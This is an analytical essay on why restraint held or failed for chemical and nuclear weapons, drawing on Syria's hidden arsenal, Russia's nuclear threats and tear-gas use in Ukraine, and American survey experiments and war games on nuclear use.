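The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start. Its inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues over the years, and 19 were still open in May 2026. Some of those involved large quantities of agents and munitions that might never have been declared. In 2021 the convention's members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. Without the government's cooperation, the inspectors could do little more than repeat their requests for information.

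Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Assad in December 2024. The group promised to protect chemical weapons sites and not to use the weapons under any circumstances, as the British diplomat David True noted in *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*. Israel bombed suspected chemical sites and other military targets without waiting to see whether the group would keep its promise. Israel's foreign minister said this was done so that the weapons would not "fall into the hands of radicals". Flatoff reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, later said the bombing had made it harder to find what remained.

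Inspectors have been returning to Syria since March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the program. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, and their finds included buried barrels containing chemical warfare agent. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site before anyone could establish what they held, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The war with Iran forced the inspectors to leave in March 2026, and they returned at the beginning of May.

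Inspectors and Syrian teams made the main discovery that month, finding more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and raw ingredients for sarin at undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that the bombs matched the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and the rockets matched the type used at Ghouta. Assad had therefore kept the means to carry out such attacks through eleven years of membership in a treaty that banned them.

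The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records that in June the new government declared another production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, and two storage sites. In July the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with American and Russian support. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and equipment. Because the bombs were empty, destroying them removed evidence of past attacks more than it removed a present danger. The OPCW has said that its destruction plans must preserve that evidence.

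On 23 November a Syrian minister told the convention's members in The Hague that Syria had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, and called it a historic turning point (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, Syrian state news agency). The next day the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that a team had found what seemed to be more production or weapons equipment earlier that month (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, same agency). Katoub doubts that Syria will be able to produce a completely accurate declaration.

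### What the denials show

Neither Saddam nor Assad ever argued that gas was a legitimate weapon like any other. Assad called the Khan Shaykhun attack a complete fabrication. When Aziz finally admitted that Iraq had used gas, he excused it by saying that Iran had used it first, the exception that the Geneva Protocol's reservations allow. As a prisoner, Saddam repeated that Iran had gone first and, when the FBI pressed him about Iraq's use, replied, "I am not going to answer that", as The Independent reported.

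People who think the norm is strong cite such evasions as evidence. The World Court reasoned similarly in a 1986 case about the use of force, holding that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it but defends itself by appealing to an exception. By this standard, Halabja and Ghouta damaged the ban on gas less than the Second World War damaged the limits on bombing cities, because both sides in that war stopped apologizing for such bombing.

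The opposing view is that a rule does little for the victims of gas attacks if it only makes the attackers lie. Al-Majid's recording supports this view, because he showed open contempt for the rule among his own officials. Saddam's secretary told the FBI that the phrase "special ammunition" in Iraqi orders meant chemical weapons, according to Paperless Archives' *Saddam Hussein & Top Iraqi Officials FBI Files*. The use of a euphemism in secret orders was more likely ordinary military secrecy than a sign of embarrassment.

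The denials are good evidence that both governments expected exposure to harm them, but not that they disliked using gas. The denials also reduced that harm. A denial could work without convincing everyone, because it gave friendly governments an excuse to do nothing. American officials used such an excuse when they claimed that Iraq was not solely to blame for Halabja. Russia protected Assad at the United Nations for years, and in September 2026 it was still accusing the OPCW of having politicized the Syrian case. C therefore depends on which governments are friendly to the offender and how much they want to believe its denials.

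Still, a government that has to deny its gas attacks can't use gas as freely as artillery. After Ghouta, Assad's forces mostly used small amounts of a weaker chemical, and gas caused well under one percent of the deaths in the war. The norm partly explains that low share, even though Assad did not believe in it. But the norm did not protect the people his forces killed with conventional bombs instead, often in the same towns, and foreign leaders seldom threatened to punish him for those deaths.

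New evidence may soon make it easier to judge whether Syrian officials despised the rule in private, as al-Majid did. The new government has given the OPCW more than 60,000 pages of documents from the old program, and Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September that the country was preparing its first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons.

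## The Soviet Union and Russia: nuclear restraint and gas in Ukraine

Most of the evidence for a nuclear taboo comes from American officials, and Tannenwald concedes that a democracy may be an easy case. The Soviet Union is a harder one. Its leaders faced no contested elections or critical press, and they backed a worldwide petition against the bomb while building their own. Moral restraint by such leaders would show that the aversion does not depend on liberal politics. If they held back only because the United States could destroy them, their record is weak evidence about hostile actors who feel safe.

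Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine raised the question again and allows a comparison between nuclear and chemical restraint. Russia has not used nuclear weapons there, but Ukraine and many Western governments accuse its troops of using gas thousands of times.

### The Soviet record

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the fighting that followed killed dozens of soldiers. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had very few. That August a Soviet embassy officer in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites.

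Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to end the Chinese threat for good with very large nuclear bombs. According to Shevchenko, other officers objected that one or two bombs would not defeat so large a country and that many would risk a world war. His account is secondhand, and he wrote it for Western readers. If it is roughly right, the officers objected because of the consequences of an attack. Soviet threats also got China to agree to border talks that October without an attack.

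The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989 and then withdrew. The Afghan resistance had no nuclear weapons, so Tannenwald counts the war among the cases that deterrence cannot explain. But guerrillas in mountains are poor nuclear targets, for much the same reasons the JASON scientists gave about Vietnam. There is no known record of the Soviet leadership debating nuclear use there, which is equally consistent with a taboo and with nuclear weapons being useless in that war.

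The best evidence of personal aversion concerns Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982. After the Soviet collapse, General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, described a 1972 exercise to American interviewers. Officers briefed Brezhnev on a war in which an American first strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then had him press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he kept asking Grechko whether this was really only an exercise. His horror seems genuine, but he had just heard how his own country would be destroyed, so we can't infer from it how he would have felt about bombing an enemy that could not hit back.

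In June 1982 Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union would never use nuclear weapons first. East German military files that became available after reunification described plans to use nuclear and chemical weapons at the start of a war in Europe, even if NATO used only conventional weapons. Other Warsaw Pact plans, including one from 1979 that Poland later published, presented the strikes as a response to a NATO nuclear attack, so historians disagree about what Soviet commanders intended. The promise was in any case impossible to verify and required Moscow to give up almost nothing, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

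Soviet leaders clearly dreaded nuclear war, but they had good reason to, whether or not they thought nuclear weapons were wrong. So the Soviet record is consistent with a taboo but is weak evidence of one.

### The crisis of autumn 2022

Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, so it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer a nuclear attack. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences they have never seen", and three days later he put his nuclear forces on special alert. The United States did not raise its own alert level and postponed a missile test. *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022) took this as some evidence that the taboo was durable. It also argued that threats weaken a taboo without breaking it, because they make nuclear use seem less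 unthinkable.

The danger grew in September, when a Ukrainian offensive routed Russian troops near Kharkiv. Putin called up reservists, said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory, and added that he was not bluffing. On 30 September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and remarked that the United States had set a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American officials said they saw no sign of Russia preparing its nuclear weapons, but they received intelligence that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how to use a tactical nuclear weapon.

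Accounts differ on how large a risk Washington saw. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in his book *War* that the White House estimate rose from 5 percent to 10 percent and then to 50 percent. David Sanger of the *New York Times* described the highest figure as conditional, reporting that the CIA thought the chance might reach 50 percent or more if Russian lines in the south collapsed and Ukrainian forces looked able to retake Crimea. William Burns, who led the CIA at the time, later confirmed that he had seen a genuine risk but gave no number.

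The condition was never met. In early November Russia pulled some 30,000 troops back across the Dnieper in reasonably good order and abandoned the city of Kherson. The fact that Russia used no nuclear weapons that winter therefore does not refute the CIA's estimate. The retreat does show that Putin preferred losing Kherson to using a nuclear weapon, even though he had annexed it six weeks earlier and promised to defend it by any means.

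American officials had meanwhile been warning Moscow. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke publicly of "catastrophic consequences" and said that he had been more specific in private. According to Woodward, Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, told his Russian counterpart in October that nuclear use on any scale would make the United States reconsider the limits on its own role in Ukraine and would isolate Russia more than Russians could fully appreciate. Burns repeated the warning to the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara on 14 November.

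Russia's partners also spoke out against the use of nuclear weapons. On 26 October the Indian defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that no side should resort to them. On 4 November Xi Jinping, hosting the German chancellor in Beijing, called on the world to oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Later that month the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies to which Russia belongs, declared both the use and the threat of use inadmissible (Eblenkamp, 2026, *Nuclear weapons*).

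### A lower threshold on paper

In November 2024, as the United States was letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia, Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack endangered the state's existence. The new one allows it if a conventional attack threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or if Russia learns that large numbers of missiles or drones are crossing its border. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), which summarizes work by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, describes these changes. The doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which is how Russia describes the war in Ukraine.

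Ukraine kept striking targets inside Russia with drones and missiles, and in June 2025 it destroyed or damaged bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, tried to explain why in a law journal article on 23 November 2026. According to Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, he wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already given Russia cause to consider a nuclear strike, but that Russia weighed all the factors and kept its response proportionate to the damage. He added that Moscow had not yet seen a "direct need" for nuclear weapons.

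ISW interprets such statements as part of a centralized campaign to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine. This is plausible, because a doctrine that permits a nuclear strike does not oblige anyone to order it, and a vague threshold is useful for making threats. But each time Ukraine crosses a declared threshold and no nuclear strike follows, the next threat becomes less believable. The Russian government might eventually feel pressure to prove that it meant what it said.

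Putin has lately been more reassuring than his subordinates. On 1 October 2026 he called the present moment dangerous and said nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026). In November he joined Trump and Xi in affirming that a nuclear war must never be fought. On 25 November Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy in the peace talks, said Putin had assured American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The next day a senior Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war with Russia". *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) reported both remarks.

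Kushner wants a deal, so he has a motive to present Putin as reasonable, and Putin can withdraw an assurance as easily as he gave it. Even so, the assurance would give Putin more to lose from a nuclear attack, since he would be deceiving the American president as well as attacking Ukraine.

### Why Russia has not used a nuclear weapon

Russia would probably gain little militarily from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops are spread thinly along a front of more than 1,000 kilometers, and drones have made both armies disperse further. One small warhead might stop a local attack, but changing the course of the war would take many. Russia would be using them on land that it claims as its own and where its soldiers would have to fight afterwards. On 27 October 2022, Putin said of a nuclear strike on Ukraine, "There is no point in that, neither political nor military."

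Poor targets can't fully explain Russia's restraint, though. Russia might use a nuclear weapon to shock Ukraine into surrendering or to scare off its suppliers, and the number of soldiers killed would hardly matter for that purpose. The benefit (B in the inequality) could then be large, and something else would have to outweigh it.

The threatened Western response is the obvious possible explanation for Russia's nuclear restraint. American officials kept the details vague, but David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, publicly guessed that NATO would destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine and sink its Black Sea Fleet. A conventional response was more credible than a nuclear one, because it would not have required an American president to start a nuclear exchange over a country that was not an ally. Russia also avoided openly attacking NATO territory in 2022, although weapons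 for Ukraine crossed it every day, so it evidently took the prospect of fighting NATO seriously. However, Russia could have answered a NATO attack with more nuclear weapons, and Putin may have doubted that the Americans would take that risk.

Pressure from China and India could have hurt Russia in a way that Western disapproval could not, because the two countries were buying much of the oil that Russia could no longer sell in Europe. Burns said in December 2022 that their concerns were having an effect on the Russians. But it is hard to give Xi's public statement much credit, because it came eight days after Putin said there was no point in a nuclear strike. Singh's call came the day before Putin's remark. If China influenced the decision, it probably did so earlier and in private.

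The Russian record contains nothing like the remark by Bush's chief of staff in 1991 that "we just don't do things like that." Putin and Medvedev talk about need, purpose and proportion, which belong to the logic of consequences. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they feel no aversion to nuclear weapons. A government that relies on nuclear threats cannot admit that it finds the weapons unthinkable without undermining those threats, so its leaders would talk this way even if they had private scruples. Putin's threats do depend on other people's aversion, since they would frighten Western voters much less if most people regarded a small nuclear weapon as a big conventional one.

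All the external pressures on Russia in 2022 favored restraint, so their effects cannot be separated using this crisis alone. Fear of the response (R) and the damage to Russia's reputation (C) are together enough to explain the outcome without any internalized aversion (M). The CIA could not tell whether they would still have been enough if the Russian army had been trapped at Kherson.

### Tear gas and chloropicrin in the trenches

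CS is a tear gas that police use on crowds. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this but forbids the use of riot-control agents as a method of warfare. When CS fills a dugout, soldiers without masks have to choose between suffocating and running into enemy fire, and a commander under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from a deadlier agent. Chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War, is more toxic than CS and can kill at high concentrations in an enclosed space.

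Some Russians spoke openly about using tear gas at first. In May 2023 Vladislav Vodolazsky, a battalion commander, said he had dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian troops, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. That same month, a Kremlin-backed news channel reported on the use of tear gas grenades. The Kremlin has always denied breaking the convention.

On 1 May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin and riot-control agents, probably to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. It sanctioned three Russian government bodies and four companies over the chemical program. *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2024) reports that six days later the OPCW called both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated" and noted that no member had formally asked it to act.

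Ukraine then asked the OPCW for technical assistance. In November the OPCW (2024) announced that two laboratories had independently found CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. In February 2025 it confirmed CS in three more incidents, all from October 2024. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), published in June, describes a further case. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of a small drone and recognized his own position. His commander shot at the drone when it was about 30 meters away, and it crashed and burned. The guards found two grenades beside the wreck. Laboratories detected CS in both grenades, in nearby soil and plants, and at very low levels on the drone's frame. The inspectors checked the time stamps on the guards' photographs and phone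 messages and concluded that nobody had broken the chain of custody.

None of the three OPCW reports identified who had used the gas. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2025) quotes OPCW staff explaining that, under the terms of Ukraine's request, their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". The OPCW also has not confirmed the use of chloropicrin. The laboratories in the Mariivka case looked for the chemicals on the convention's lists, which include chloropicrin, but the summary of their results mentions only CS and related substances.

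The claim that Russia has used chloropicrin therefore depends on government statements. FDD (2025), a brief by a hawkish Washington research institute, says an American government laboratory based its finding on the filter of a Ukrainian gas mask. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said they could confirm that Russia was using chloropicrin, that using both chemicals had become standard practice, and that the military leadership supported it. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) adds that Russia was recruiting scientists for its chemical program. The services did not publish their evidence, and The Star's *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify whether either side had used banned chemicals.

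Ukraine keeps a running count of incidents since February 2022. FDD (2024) and the institute's 2025 brief give the first two totals below. Ukraine (2026) reported the third to the OPCW's council, and Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the latest.

| Date | Incidents counted by Ukraine | Increase over the previous eight months |
|---|---|---|
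| November 2024 | 4,600 | |
| July 2025 | 9,905 | about 5,300 |
| March 2026 | 12,500 | about 2,600 |
| November 2026 | 14,000 | about 1,500 |

The totals are one side's figures, and most are rounded minimums. If they are roughly right, gas use became routine between late 2024 and mid-2025 and has since declined but not stopped. By July 2025, Ukraine had attributed three deaths directly to the chemicals, and soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of the incidents counted by November 2026. The Dutch ministry thinks the indirect toll is far higher, because other weapons killed many soldiers after the gas drove them out of cover.

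### The dispute in The Hague

Russia's responses to these findings have not been fully consistent. In November 2024 it told the OPCW that the investigation proved only that Ukraine had used riot-control agents against Russia. In 2025 it said the reports contained "discrepancies" and questioned the chain of custody. TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* recorded that, after the Mariivka report, Russia's mission argued that a request for technical assistance gave the OPCW no right to interview witnesses or investigate, and complained that the OPCW had ignored Russia's own evidence.

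Moscow has made many accusations of its own. In July 2025 its foreign ministry said that Russian security officers had found a Ukrainian store of chloropicrin weapons, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of ‘widespread’ chemical weapons use in Ukraine* (2025). A year later Russia gave the OPCW material about smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, which Russia said its troops had found in Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026). No OPCW report has confirmed Ukrainian use, partly because inspectors have not examined the Russian evidence on site.

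They may be tested soon. Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), of the convention, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026). Ukraine used the same provision, which Russia's mission had said did not cover an investigation. Fenin's *Следствие везли* (2026) says that Moscow expects the visit in 2027.

In November 2026 Ukraine went beyond the OPCW's findings by blaming the Russian military for a tear gas attack. Its 79-page national report concerns a grenade that a drone dropped into a trench in September 2024. OPCW laboratories confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the scene, and investigators found a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. The Associated Press called it the first investigation to link tear gas in Ukraine to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian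 investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). UNN's *Полковнику рф оголосили підозру за накази застосовувати хімічну зброю проти українських військових* (2026) reports that Ukrainian prosecutors also named a Russian colonel as a suspect, saying that he had ordered such attacks.

The convention's members met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot-control agents, and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). He also accused the West of supplying Ukraine with chemical agents. Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat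 on the OPCW's executive council, receiving only 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia (UNN, *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*, 2026).

The OPCW confirmed the chemical and approved of how Ukraine had handled the evidence, which is a narrower endorsement than some headlines suggested. The attribution to Russia is Ukraine's, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Still, it is hard to believe that Ukraine staged the evidence. It would have had to plant grenades in its own trenches for years and fool the inspectors repeatedly, while a Russian commander falsely took credit for attacks of the same kind. The evidence that Russian troops use tear gas is strong. The evidence that they use chloropicrin is reasonably good, but the public has to take more of it on trust.

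### Why one restraint held and the other gave way

In Ukraine, Russia has maintained its restraint on nuclear weapons but let its restraint on gas erode. Neither its hostility toward Ukraine nor its political system can explain the difference, because both are the same in each case.

First, gas was more useful than nuclear weapons. In trench warfare, a small drone can drop a gas grenade at the mouth of a dugout, and the men who run out are easy targets. Even if the gas kills no one, it makes Russia's existing weapons more effective with almost no drawback, whereas a nuclear explosion would disrupt the Russian army's own operations.

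The expected punishment differed even more. In 2022 the United States threatened to intervene if Russia used a nuclear weapon, and China and India signalled their opposition. No government has publicly threatened to fight Russia over tear gas. Western countries had already imposed sanctions over the invasion, so a few more added little, and Russia can tolerate losing a vote in The Hague. Ukraine could retaliate with tear gas, but that would hardly deter an army willing to take enormous losses, and it would risk the Western support Ukraine depends on.

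Russia also benefited from slow confirmation of its gas use. The OPCW's first laboratory confirmation came more than two and a half years after the invasion, and it took another two years for anyone to publish an investigation naming Russian forces. By then the use of gas was routine. No single grenade among thousands was serious enough to provoke a crisis, whereas the first nuclear explosion would have provoked one within minutes.

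Different people also make the two decisions. Nuclear restraint depends on Putin and a few men around him, because only they can release a nuclear weapon, whereas ordinary units have access to tear gas grenades. A battalion commander who wants to clear a trench faces few of the diplomatic consequences, and he may not think of CS as a chemical weapon, since police use it on civilians. American commanders in Vietnam also distinguished CS from chemical weapons. If the Dutch and German intelligence services are right, Russian leaders later supported the use of gas, but the troops may not have needed an order from Moscow to start.

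The excuse that the gas is only police equipment does not cover chloropicrin. But troops who are used to dropping gas grenades need no new tactics to drop more toxic ones, and nobody can see the difference from a distance. Assad's forces had used the ambiguity of chlorine in a similar way.

Russia has not abandoned all restraint in chemical warfare. Western governments have publicly accused it of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin on the battlefield, but not nerve agents. Moral aversion is unlikely to explain this restraint. Britain held the Russian state responsible for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Western governments also blamed it for the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, in which the OPCW confirmed a nerve agent of the same family. Russia denied involvement both times. Such denials are possible when the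 poisoners are unidentified, but Russia would have almost no room to deny a nerve-agent attack on a Ukrainian brigade.

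## Surveys and war games that test how firmly people refuse nuclear use

In 2022 Russia lacked good targets for nuclear weapons, faced American threats and had nervous partners, so we cannot tell from the crisis which of these mattered most. Researchers can test the effect of changing only one condition in an experiment. Political scientists have done this with thousands of ordinary people, who read about an imaginary war and choose a weapon. The nearest equivalent for officials is the record of Cold War games in which American generals and diplomats acted out crises.

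### One target, two weapons

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the best-known of these experiments in 2013 as *Atomic Aversion*. A national sample of Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with a nuclear or a conventional strike, and either would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version of the story. Each respondent read one version, chosen at random, and said which strike they preferred.

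Each participant read a randomly assigned version, so the groups should have had similar moral views on average. The versions differed in the benefit of the nuclear strike over the best alternative (B in the inequality), which was zero in the first and large in the third. If people regard nuclear use as forbidden, few should choose it however large B becomes, but if they only dislike it, more should choose it as B rises.

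Slightly under a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as the conventional strike, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. People who opposed the nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is fear of delayed retaliation (R) rather than an internalized aversion (M).

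The taboo may be stronger than "weak" suggests. In the third version, about half of the respondents accepted a much higher risk that al-Qaeda would keep its laboratory in order to avoid a nuclear explosion. But the experiment rules out a taboo that most Americans hold regardless of circumstances.

### Twenty thousand soldiers or two million civilians

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated Truman's 1945 choice in a modern setting. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf in response to sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill two million.

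Sixty percent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranians to avoid a ground invasion, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Some of them may have been standing by a president whose decision they would not have made. When respondents had to choose for themselves, just under half preferred the strike to the ground war. More than 60 percent approved of a conventional raid designed to kill 100,000 civilians. The word "nuclear" therefore seems to have put some people off, but most still accepted the deliberate killing of civilians, which the laws of war prohibit.

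Most supporters of the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. Respondents who approved of the death penalty were also more willing to use the bomb.

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed 2,957 Americans in the fall of 2024, using the Iran story again. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000. One version gave no number of deaths and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. In every version the United States would eventually win without the bomb.

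About one in seven respondents chose the nuclear strike when the scenario mentioned no American deaths. More than a fifth chose it when 100 American soldiers were at risk, although the bomb would kill at least a thousand times as many civilians. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50 percent chose the strike if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 35.9 percent chose it if it would kill two million. The number of Iranian deaths made little difference to support for the strike until 8,000 or more Americans were at risk.

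Respondents were more willing to use a nuclear weapon to save 8,000 soldiers when this reduced American losses to zero than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000. Their answers also depended on how punitive they were, which Slovic and colleagues measured with eight questions on subjects such as the death penalty, belief in hell and whether some people deserve to suffer. Among the most punitive third, over 40 percent would have used a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a nuclear strike, but the gap was much smaller among people who were equally punitive.

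The levels of support in 2024 are not directly comparable with those of 2015, because Slovic and colleagues used paid online volunteers, most of whom had attended college, and recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Comparisons within their study are more reliable, and they suggest that M varies greatly from person to person and partly reflects general feelings about punishment. This is worrying for a restraint that depends on one leader, because the average citizen's aversion is a poor guide to the leader's.

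### Allies and other publics

Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), tested some scholars' suspicion that Americans were unusually hawkish by putting similar questions to people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing. In all four countries, a majority or near majority supported nuclear use when it was more effective than conventional weapons, support fell as civilian deaths rose, and absolute prohibitions had little influence on respondents' answers.

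Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction from NSC 68, the 1950 American strategy paper, that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while proportionately more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. He ran survey experiments in the United States and India, which he described in Lawfare. The scenarios concerned a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a deeply buried weapons laboratory, and he varied which country used the nuclear weapon.

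Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country was responsible. Support was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when respondents' own government did. If these answers are a good guide to the reputation cost (C), a government that used a nuclear weapon might lose less goodwill among friendly publics than Dulles feared in 1953. But none of the targets in the stories had nuclear weapons, and people in allied countries might react differently if they thought the next bomb could fall on them.

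All five countries in these two projects are nuclear-armed democracies, so the results do not show whether people in Russia, China or Pakistan would answer the same way.

### Officials in war games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied people closer to the decision to launch a nuclear weapon than ordinary citizens are, using the records of 26 American war games from 1958 to 1972. Senior officials and officers played through an invented crisis, decided what the United States should do, and then discussed their reasons. Some players also took part in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic Schelling's games were.

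Players in the war games often refused to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports Pauly's count of the reasons, several of which could come up in a single game.

| Reason for restraint | Games in which players mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Little practical use | 9 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 at most |
| Fear of setting a precedent | 1 |

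In five games, fear of retaliation was the only recorded reason for not using nuclear weapons, and in one game the only recorded reason was their lack of practical use. Players never gave reputation, ethics or precedent as their only reason. As Ludvik points out, we therefore can't tell from the games whether any of these three would have been enough by itself to prevent nuclear use.

Ludvik also disputes about a quarter of Pauly's classifications. In a 1972 game, for instance, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting, and nobody would assure them that the conflict would not escalate. Pauly classified this as fear of retaliation, but it was at least as much a judgment about usefulness. Other records give too little detail about the crisis. One game concerned Poland, and if its crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene,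 a taboo is not needed to explain why the players did not use nuclear weapons.

A game called DETEX is more informative, because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still did not see how nuclear bombing could deter further attack. They may have judged the military situation correctly, but they may also have disliked the option and looked for a practical reason to reject it, as officers in Korea may have done when they reported a shortage of targets.

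Ludvik treats the near absence of moral language as evidence that policymakers did not share a nuclear taboo. This absence counts against the strongest version of Tannenwald's argument, since players who felt such a taboo could have mentioned it in the discussions afterwards. But officials who object to nuclear weapons on moral grounds often argue in military terms, as the JASON scientists did in their 1967 report. Players who found nuclear use unthinkable might also have seen no need to discuss it.

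The games provide better evidence that officials and the public differ. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. Experience seems to have made the officials more restrained, perhaps because they could imagine what the other side would do next. If so, their caution came from anticipating the enemy's response and might not have carried over to an enemy that could not respond.

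Professional background mattered among experts too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, describes mathematicians who were quick to use nuclear weapons and social scientists who held back. The mathematicians were not necessarily callous. Many people at RAND had fled from or lived through the Second World War, and those who thought a nuclear war almost inevitable had less reason to uphold a norm they expected someone to break anyway.

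More recent games have focused on China. A report that The Republic of Agora (2024) republished describes 15 games in which experts played out a war over Taiwan. The games' designers wanted to know what creates the most pressure to use nuclear weapons and what happens if someone uses them. They did not try to estimate how likely nuclear use would be. The pressure was greatest on the Chinese teams when their invasion was failing, which resembles the situation the CIA feared in Ukraine in 2022.

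### Taboo trade-offs and tragic ones

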